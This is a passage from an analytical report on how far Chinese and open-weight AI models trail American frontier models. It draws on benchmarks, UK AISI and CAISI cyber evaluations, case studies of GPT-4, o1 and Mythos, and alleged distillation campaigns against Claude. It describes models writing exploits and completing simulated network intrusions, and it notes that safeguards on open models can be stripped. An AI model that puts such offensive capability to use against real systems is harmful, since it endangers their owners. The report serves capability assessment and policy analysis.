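| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 46% | 79% |

The science and mathematics tests have become too easy to separate these models well. V4 Pro answers 90% of the science questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answers 96%, but that six-point difference means V4 Pro makes about two and a half times as many mistakes. CAISI combined the results of all its tests using a method much like Epoch AI's. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

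Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2's programming ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, a private benchmark built by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

The comparison of 17 benchmarks supports the same conclusion with more data. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers may accidentally train models on a public test's questions, because copies are all over the internet, or deliberately train them on similar questions. Either would raise a model's score more than its ability to do real work.

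Followers are not the only laboratories that practise for tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many laboratories buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on, and calls this the industry standard. If every laboratory did this equally, all scores would rise and the lag would stay roughly the same. The practice makes followers look closer only if they do more of it, or if the leaders' models are also better at things that nobody tests. The article says the second is likely, and that GLM-5.3 is narrower than the best American models.

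Practice does not fully explain the difference between public and private tests. All three reasoning tests in the set of 17 are private, so followers might do worse on private tests partly because they are worse at reasoning. DeepSeek also did poorly on CAISI's hacking puzzles, which are public, so publishing the questions does not always close a gap. Some tests that count as private have also leaked a little, mostly to the leaders. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Early access would have helped the leader pass each score sooner, which would have lengthened the measured lag.

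With those reservations, followers' lag on unfamiliar work is probably closer to eight months than four. Private tests resemble such work more than public tests do, and Epoch AI warns that its open-weight figure may be too low for this reason.

### Which skills the test covers

A model's lag depends on how it is measured. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about six months behind on CAISI's full set of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind according to yaroslavvb, the smallest gap on record for a leading open model, but eight months behind according to CAISI.

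Even within hacking, the lag depends on the length of the job. UK AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before it, and V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months before it. UK AISI also gave them a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking, so V4 Pro's lag on this attack falls outside the headline range of four to seven months.

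Small weaknesses matter more in long tasks, but UK AISI cannot tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked some hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. It also treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

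GLM-5.3 lags Anthropic's Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws but not at finding them, according to Zhipu's figures in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of detecting vulnerabilities, slightly above Mythos 5. On the browser test, which requires a working attack, it scored 54% and Mythos 5 scored 78%.

The lag UK AISI measures for open models has clearly shortened, from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025 to four to seven months for newer ones. But GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were catching up with models from February 2026 or earlier. Two months later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded, and the institute cautions that its results do not predict how long followers will take to match them.

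A lag in capability can also overstate how well defenders are protected. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven of theirs. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in nine attempts is about 61%. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for a low success rate, though they don't help a model that can never finish. They can also be cheap. UK AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, which cost about $85 a run for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

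### Hosting and settings

Faulty hosting can make a follower's model look worse than it is. People who run private tests often avoid a Chinese developer's own service because the developer might keep their questions. They instead use an outside company that hosts the open model, and a bug in that company's software can make the answers worse without the testers noticing. This lengthens the measured lag, mostly on private tests, where the lag already looks longest.

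CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the models on its own servers. It also checked that it could reproduce the developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond. Bad hosting is therefore unlikely to explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro came out eight months behind.

Test settings still affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu supplies. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it did not look for the best way to run each one.

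Both institutes also tested American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off. This is the right way to compare capabilities, but outsiders cannot buy those versions. For a criminal, the practical lag is shorter than the measured one, because someone misusing a public American model will run into refusals and may lose the account, while anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards.

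### Release dates and unreleased models

Companies wait different lengths of time to release a finished model, so a lag between release dates needs a correction:

lag in development = lag in release + leader's delay − follower's delay

If a leader holds a model back for four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and a follower waits one month to release its own, a release lag of five months means a development lag of eight. Epoch AI gives unreleased models as a second reason its figure may be too low. The correction is hard to apply because companies seldom announce when they finished training.

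Followers have also begun to delay publishing their weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to finish its safety work. These delays are too short to matter much yet, but longer ones would put open-weight models further behind without making the companies any less capable.

### Leads among American companies

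American labs overtake one another much faster than Chinese labs catch up with them. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI led Epoch AI's index for about 15 weeks. The lead then changed hands four times in less than four months.

| Date | New leader | Model | Margin over the previous best | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.5 points | 3 weeks |
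| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.7 points | 10 weeks |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 points | 2 weeks |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.1 points | At least 12 weeks |

(OpenAI twice replaced its own leading model, so these are the companies' times in the lead, not the models'.)

The four completed spells in the lead, including OpenAI's first, lasted a median of about seven weeks. Four spells are too few for a reliable average, and three of the lead changes were decided by about a point or less. That is well within the index's margin of error, so slightly different tests might have produced a different order. On 5 February 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that outscored every earlier model, and Anthropic missed the lead by 0.6 points.

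Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 when it was released on 8 April, two months after the frontier first passed that level. Claude Opus 4.7, released a week later, was also about two months behind by this measure. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 was five months behind that same month, more than twice the lag of the two American models.

An American company that paused alone could therefore expect its American rivals to pass it within weeks, well before a Chinese company did. If all the American companies paused together, Chinese developers would need several months to catch up at their current pace.

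### Whether the gap widened in late 2026

In August 2026, Chinese developers seemed to have almost caught up on the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored 60, against 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November the gap was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead.

The two comparisons use different versions of the index, so the gaps are not directly comparable. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that scored 47, is a successor to Kimi K3, which scored 60 on the earlier version. It is hard to believe that Moonshot's newer model was 13 points worse, so the new scoring method must explain most of the fall. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models did somewhat worse on the tests that Artificial Analysis had added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The published scores do not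 show how much of the wider gap came from the new method and how much from newer American models.

Reports that Chinese models could fall "up to nine months" behind also need care, because the figure is a conditional forecast rather than a measurement. In Tom's Hardware, Sayem Ahmed starts from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months and writes that the gap would grow to an estimated nine if new defences against distillation slowed Chinese developers further. He doesn't say who made that estimate. A nine-month gap would not be unusual by the stricter methods, since CAISI had already found eight months in May and the private benchmarks had shown eight to ten. Comparing nine months from one method with three from another would make the gap appear to have widened when it may not have.

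Limited access to chips is the other suggested cause. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips that they could not import, using data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Department of Commerce has since tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. The two reports are consistent, since chips that Chinese customers can no longer rent would stand idle until someone else rented them.

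The curbs explain late releases better than they explain low scores. Developers trained the models on sale in November some months earlier, when chips were easier to rent. Postponing a release adds to the lag immediately, by a month for every month of delay. Any effect on model quality would come later, because a laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments for its next model.

Chinese-made chips will not quickly fill the gap. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, and Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 50 quadrillion. By that measure, it would take 25 Huawei chips to replace one of Nvidia's, and making so many chips work together is difficult. Nvidia's lead is only about fivefold in memory speed, which often limits how fast a trained model can answer. Huawei's chips may therefore be more useful for running models than for training them,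 and DeepSeek is already adapting its software to the chips.

Chinese developers also showed signs of trouble that had little to do with chips. Users seem to have been less impressed with Alibaba's Qwen 4 than with its earlier models. Among small open models, Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, tied with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B on the Artificial Analysis index. If American companies start to publish the best open models, the lag for open-weight models could shrink while the lag for Chinese models grows.

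Some weak evidence suggests that the gap was wider in late 2026. Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, which is longer than its four-month average from the spring but about the same as the six months it got with its stricter rule. Running the next models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot on the private tests that CAISI used in May and July would give better evidence, because it would show whether they trail American models by much more than eight months.

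## Three past releases and how long it took to match them

Rivals needed a year to match one model and only weeks to match another, a difference that an average lag cannot explain. OpenAI's GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview each gave their developer an unusually clear lead. Outsiders know roughly which rivals caught up and when, but less about how much it cost them.

### GPT-4

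OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom tenth. OpenAI sold access to the model but left the model's size, training data, methods and compute out of its technical report, citing competition and safety.

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year. Google's Gemini Ultra, which went on sale in February 2024, was the first serious challenger from another company. Google reported that Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 86.4% for GPT-4, but it had let Ultra work through each question up to 32 times. When both models were instead shown five worked examples first, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Ultra 83.7%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released on 4 March 2024, was a stronger challenger. By Anthropic's figures, it was only 0.4 points ahead of GPT-4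 on MMLU, but it scored 50% to GPT-4's 36% on graduate-level science questions.

By Epoch AI's index, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 was DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, about 14 months after GPT-4. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek's published figures for V2 are 21 billion active parameters and 8.1 trillion training tokens, which gives about 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek therefore needed about a twentieth of the compute, which means the compute required fell by a factor of about 13 a year. That is faster than most estimates of algorithmic progress, though V2 was an unusually efficient model and Epoch AI's definition of a match is lenient.

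By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Cloutier and colleagues think neither was much more capable than GPT-4, because OpenAI had built them to be cheaper and faster while it worked on a different kind of model. So a follower that matched the original GPT-4 in 2024 was close to the frontier. It would not have been close if OpenAI had spent the year making its best public model smarter.

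### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI previewed o1, a different kind of model, on 12 September 2024. Training it to reason greatly improved its mathematics and programming. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and published charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. It kept the training recipe secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to stop competitors from learning from it.

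Rivals already had some hints. Cloutier and colleagues point to an OpenAI paper on rewarding each step of a solution and to OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing AI that plans ahead. By mid-2024, every major lab was publishing research on giving models more time to think.

DeepSeek released R1, with open weights, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1's preview and less than seven weeks after its full release. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, and o1 had scored 79.2%, a difference of less than one question on the 30-question test. R1 scored about four points lower than o1 on graduate-level science.

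Whether R1 matched o1 depends on how many tests are counted. On the set that Cloutier and colleagues chose for reasoning models, R1 scored 12.1 points below o1. They date the catch-up to R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025, 8.5 months after the o1 preview and less than six months after the finished o1 of December 2024. The May date seems better for overall ability, though R1's release in January seems a better marker of when DeepSeek showed it had the method.

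OpenAI had already announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before R1 came out. By late May 2025, OpenAI was selling o3 and Google was selling Gemini 2.5 Pro.

#### What R1 cost

The widely quoted figure of about $5.6 million for DeepSeek's costs comes from the company's technical report on V3, the model it turned into R1. Training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. It later reported another $294,000 for the reasoning training, which brings the total to about $5.9 million.

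The number of hours is believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the same rule of thumb, training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip would have needed to perform about 330 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is ordinary for a large training run.

But the figure covers only the final run. DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments, and a rental price also leaves out salaries and the risk of owning chips that sit idle. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips during its history, but those chips also trained and ran other models. The cost of producing R1 from scratch, including failed experiments, is somewhere between the two figures, and nobody outside the company knows the exact amount.

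The $5.6 million is more fairly compared with the cost of another model's final training run. People who were astonished by the figure often compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on everything. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculates that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, ten times R1's compute would cost about $60 million. A tenfold saving is impressive but far smaller than the thousandfold saving that the comparison with billions suggests, and Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

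Only 5% of the $5.9 million went on reasoning. Most of the estimated tenfold difference therefore comes from the underlying models, which both companies could have built without knowing anything about o1. The figures suggest that a laboratory that already had a strong model and knew what to try could apply o1's method cheaply. They don't measure how much DeepSeek spent finding out what to try, or how much it gained from the outputs of OpenAI's models.

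### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls its ability to turn software flaws into working attacks a "step-change" over earlier models, and gives this as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model to Project Glasswing. This programme gave selected companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, time to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic published test results but not its training methods, and let UK AISI examine the model.

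UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a company network, and it completed about 22 steps on average, according to The Decoder. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that finishes it could probably break into a poorly protected company but might fail against a well-protected one.

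By the start of May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish the attack, succeeding in two of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports pass rates on UK AISI's hardest short tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4. If a training run takes about three months, OpenAI must have started GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the two companies reached the same level independently, or nearly so.

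Anthropic soon moved ahead again. By mid-May, UK AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

### Whether a Chinese model has matched Mythos

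In June 2026 Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported a claim that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had already matched Mythos at finding bugs. The independent test people cited compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Code, not Mythos, on one type of flaw, so it could not support that claim.

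Better evidence came out over the next five months. The table compares the main results for Chinese models with those of the American model on the same test or the closest one.

| Test | Chinese model | American model |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's 32-step attack, average steps | Kimi K3: 17 | Mythos Preview in April: about 22 |
| ExploitBench, run by CAISI | Kimi K3: 32% | Mythos Preview: 57% |
| ExploitBench, run by Zhipu | GLM-5.3: 54% | Mythos 5: 78% |
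| Anthropic's test of writing working attacks | GLM-5.3: 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% |
| Irregular's simulated attacks, finished at least once | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 |
| Vals's simulated company networks, goals met | DeepSeek: 73% | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 81% |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July, just over three months after Mythos Preview. It completed UK AISI's attack once in ten attempts, which is statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.5's two completions. If one completion counts as catching up, an open-weight model had done so by the summer. But Kimi K3 got less far on average and did much worse on ExploitBench's browser flaws. The Mythos score on that test comes from a post in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. These results support Jordan Schneider's description of Kimi K3 as "still pre-Mythos" in ChinaTalk's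 *Kimi and Xi*.

GLM-5.3 came much closer. Zhipu announced it on 14 August with a warning about its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that in September Anthropic found GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about ten. The two models were level on this test, and Zhipu had taken a little over four months to catch up. Anthropic favours restrictions on dangerous models, so it has some reason to stress an open model's capabilities, but it also had a commercial reason not to advertise a cheap rival.

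The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were released in April 2026, four months before GLM-5.3. The estimate is too rough to prove that the models were equal, but it is consistent with Anthropic's result.

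On longer attacks, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model it had tested but still well behind GPT-6 Astra, although the scenarios were not identical. GLM-5.3's results may also overstate its ability to attack a company's private software, whose code it can't recall from memory. In another Irregular test, which asked models to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs, recalled code contributed to about 80% of GLM-5.3's successes.

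In November the testing company Vals found DeepSeek closer to an OpenAI model with restricted access. In the harder of its two scenarios, which required moving from one organisation's network into another's, DeepSeek met 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's model met 27. Running DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 per attempt, and running OpenAI's model cost $17 to $46. There is no reliable figure, though, for what Zhipu spent to reach Mythos Preview's level, so we can conclude little from this case about whether catching up was cheap.

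By early December, Tang's forecast had come true for writing individual attacks, measured against the Mythos of April. It remained unproven for a complete attack on a network, because the published results did not show a Chinese model getting as far in UK AISI's test as Mythos Preview had. The forecast probably fell slightly short for general ability. Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, a September model, which would put GLM-5.3 level with the best models of February or March.

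The leaders had improved by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. Anthropic had Mythos 5, which completed 247 tasks in a timed test of developing attacks, compared with 130 for GLM-5.3, according to the Zhipu figures in eWeek. OpenAI released the still stronger GPT-6 Astra weeks later.

Zhipu may yet fulfil the forecast more completely. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November and claims the model, with about 750 billion parameters, performs like others with two to three trillion. But Zhipu published no benchmark results at the launch to support this, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Zhipu is withholding the weights until it finishes its safety work, without giving a date, and says a significantly larger model will follow soon.

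### Are followers getting faster?

Cloutier and colleagues believe that each generation of open models catches up in half the time the last one took. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each because old tests become too easy. Within each era, they scale the results on each benchmark so that the best is 100, then average across benchmarks. They then measure how long open models took to pass the closed model that began the era.

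| Era | Closed model | Open model that caught up | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 |
| Early scaling | GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | About 7.5 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |

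The claimed halving is based on the first, third and fourth rows, which fit the pattern well, but the other two rows do not. Open models took about seven and a half months to match GPT-4o, slightly less than they later took to match o1. GPT-5.2 also did better than Opus 4.5 on the same agent tests, and open models needed six months to pass GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 also matched GPT-5.2 in CAISI's separate tests, so the six-month figure is fairly reliable.

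The 17 months are the least reliable figure in the table. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 in July 2024, ten points above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, so an open model outside the comparison may well have passed GPT-3.5 Turbo months earlier. DeepSeek-V2 probably did, since Epoch AI judged it level with the stronger GPT-4 in May 2024. A shorter first interval would make the trend flatter.

The halving also cannot go on for long, because another one would cut the time to about 2.4 months, less than a typical training run. A follower that fast would be working in parallel with the leader, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5, rather than copying it.

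Cloutier and colleagues also consider whether safety testing explains the shorter times, since a leader that delays its release gives followers longer to catch up. They answer that long delays are not new. OpenAI took seven months to release GPT-4, longer than the roughly 114 days Anthropic took to release Fable, the version of Mythos for general sale, if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026.

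### Secrecy, access or the kind of advance

Secrecy about methods can't explain why the three cases differ, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept their methods secret every time. Holding back a finished model affects the dates more. DeepSeek-V2 came 14 months after GPT-4's release, but some 21 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4. R1-0528 came 8.5 months after o1's release, but the lag is more than 18 months if we add the ten months for which OpenAI kept o1 secret. The lag therefore fell much less between the two cases when measured from these earlier dates than from public release.

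Restricting access to Mythos Preview seems to have barely delayed OpenAI, which matched the model within weeks. The restrictions might have slowed Chinese developers more, since they could not train on the model's answers without access to it. But Anthropic began selling Fable in June, two months before GLM-5.3 appeared, and GPT-5.5 was already available, so Zhipu could have studied models of a similar standard. The restrictions did give the companies that had access a head start on repairs.

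I think the kind of advance best explains how long each release took to match. GPT-4's advance came mainly from scale, and few companies in 2023 had the chips or experience to train anything like it. The method behind o1 took relatively little compute to add to the kind of model that several laboratories already had. With Mythos, the quickest Chinese success was in a specific skill that a program can score automatically, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning. Followers have been slower to match its performance on long attacks, where a model must also plan and recover from mistakes.

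But that explanation came after the results, and others fit them too. The later cases also had more competitors with more chips, and by 2026 laboratories everywhere were doing large-scale reinforcement learning. Even if catch-up times had no trend, three of them would come out in descending order one time in six. The cases are also famous partly because somebody caught up dramatically, while models that followers tried and failed to match get less attention. A fairer test would take every model that set a new record, measure the time from the end of its training until a follower matched it, and include the models that no follower has matched yet.

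## How much followers gain by training on the leader's models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A follower can also do it with a competitor's model, and American companies accuse several Chinese developers of doing so on a large scale. If the accusations are true, a follower's speed depends partly on access to the leader's models, and a leader could lengthen its lead by restricting that access.

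### How distillation works

The follower collects a large set of tasks, such as programming problems, and sends them to the leader's model. It saves the replies, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and discards the bad ones. For mathematics and code, a program can do much of this filtering. The follower then trains its own model to predict the saved text one token at a time, much as developers pretrain models on internet text.

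According to Epoch AI, researchers originally used "distillation" more narrowly, to mean training a student model on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone, but customers of a closed model usually see only the text.

Distillation saves a follower the most when the leader's model acquired a skill through expensive reinforcement learning. Suppose a model in training solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. The leader then generates about 10 million tokens per success, and may learn only whether each attempt was right or wrong. A follower that gives the finished model the same problem gets a worked solution in about 10,000 tokens, and the follower's model can learn from every token. Distillation helps much less with facts that the leader's model learned from public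 web pages, since the follower can train on those pages directly.

When DeepSeek developed R1, it compared the two methods on the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. DeepSeek reported that the model scored 47% on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after training on R1's answers instead.

### What the students learned

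DeepSeek trained several sizes of Qwen model on the same 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at about 4 billion tokens. The teacher model, R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token.

| Model | AIME | MATH (easier competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
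| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student reached most of R1's score on the easier mathematics but only a little over a third of it on the AIME. It had learned little about answering the science questions, where guessing gets 25%. Small students can still improve a lot, though. The Hindustan Times cites a study in which a small model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 of the teacher's examples.

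Distillation replaced reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter student, but the model it was built on still had to be pretrained. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the 32-billion model would have taken about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations before DeepSeek began distilling, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates for R1 itself.

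That saved little money in R1's case, because reasoning training made up only 5% of DeepSeek's reported training cost. It could save much more now. SemiAnalysis estimated that by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic would use 55% of their compute for post-training and 7% for pretraining. If a follower divided its compute the same way, replacing half of its post-training with distillation would cut the combined cost of the two stages by a factor of 1.8. Replacing three-quarters would cut it by a factor of three, and replacing all of it by a factor of nine.

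Epoch AI's Anson Ho reached a similar range from other evidence, which he calls patchy. Distilled Qwen models matched ordinary models that had used several times more pretraining compute on the science questions, and at least a hundred times more on MATH. Because each of those results comes from a single test, he also looked at Olmo 3 to estimate the effect on broad ability. This open model outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models also seem to be several times smaller than their teachers, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Ho concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but not by the tenfold that would make up for the followers' shortage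 of compute.

### Where copying falls short

Test scores can overstate a student model's ability. OpenAI's mini models often do worse than their teachers on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge, and Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth. A follower that wants a broad frontier model therefore still has to train a large one.

Copied answers are also a poor substitute for practice on long tasks. A transcript of a successful programming job contains the teacher model's steps, but the student model will make mistakes that the teacher never made and must learn to recover from them. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argues that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning.

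A leader's model can make that stage cheaper too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Zhipu used Claude to write tasks and filter training data, and that Xiaomi used it to rebuild programming environments from records of old sessions. Ho's estimate covers only training on the teacher's outputs, so it may leave out some of this help.

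Anthropic also disputes that the gains are narrow. It says that in its own research, distilled reasoning improved a model's abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. Better general reasoning could plausibly have this effect, but the company gives no figures that can be compared with Ho's.

### The alleged campaigns

TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that, in a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Eleven days later, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had broken its rules by exchanging over 16 million messages with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on programming, the use of software tools and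 reasoning through long tasks. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release.

Lambert suggests an exchange might contain about 10,000 tokens. At that length, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens, over 30 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the students in the table above. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have yielded only 1.5 billion, so even if the February accusation is entirely true, those exchanges cannot account for much of DeepSeek's progress.

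The numbers in Anthropic's September report are far larger.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

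These add up to about 190 million exchanges in five months, but the totals cover such different periods that they are a poor way to rank the companies. At its July pace, DeepSeek would have passed Moonshot's three-month total in 27 days. Not every exchange provided a new example to learn from. Most of Zhipu's requests were for Claude to clean up transcripts that Zhipu already had. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of their own customers' requests without telling the customers, and kept the results for training.

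Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, before releasing GLM-5.3, collected solutions to hacking puzzles from another American company's best model and had an older Claude model grade them. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos itself. If this account is right, Zhipu caught up quickly with Mythos Preview at writing attacks partly by copying a narrow skill, which is where distillation works best.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese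 government was "likely" aware of it.

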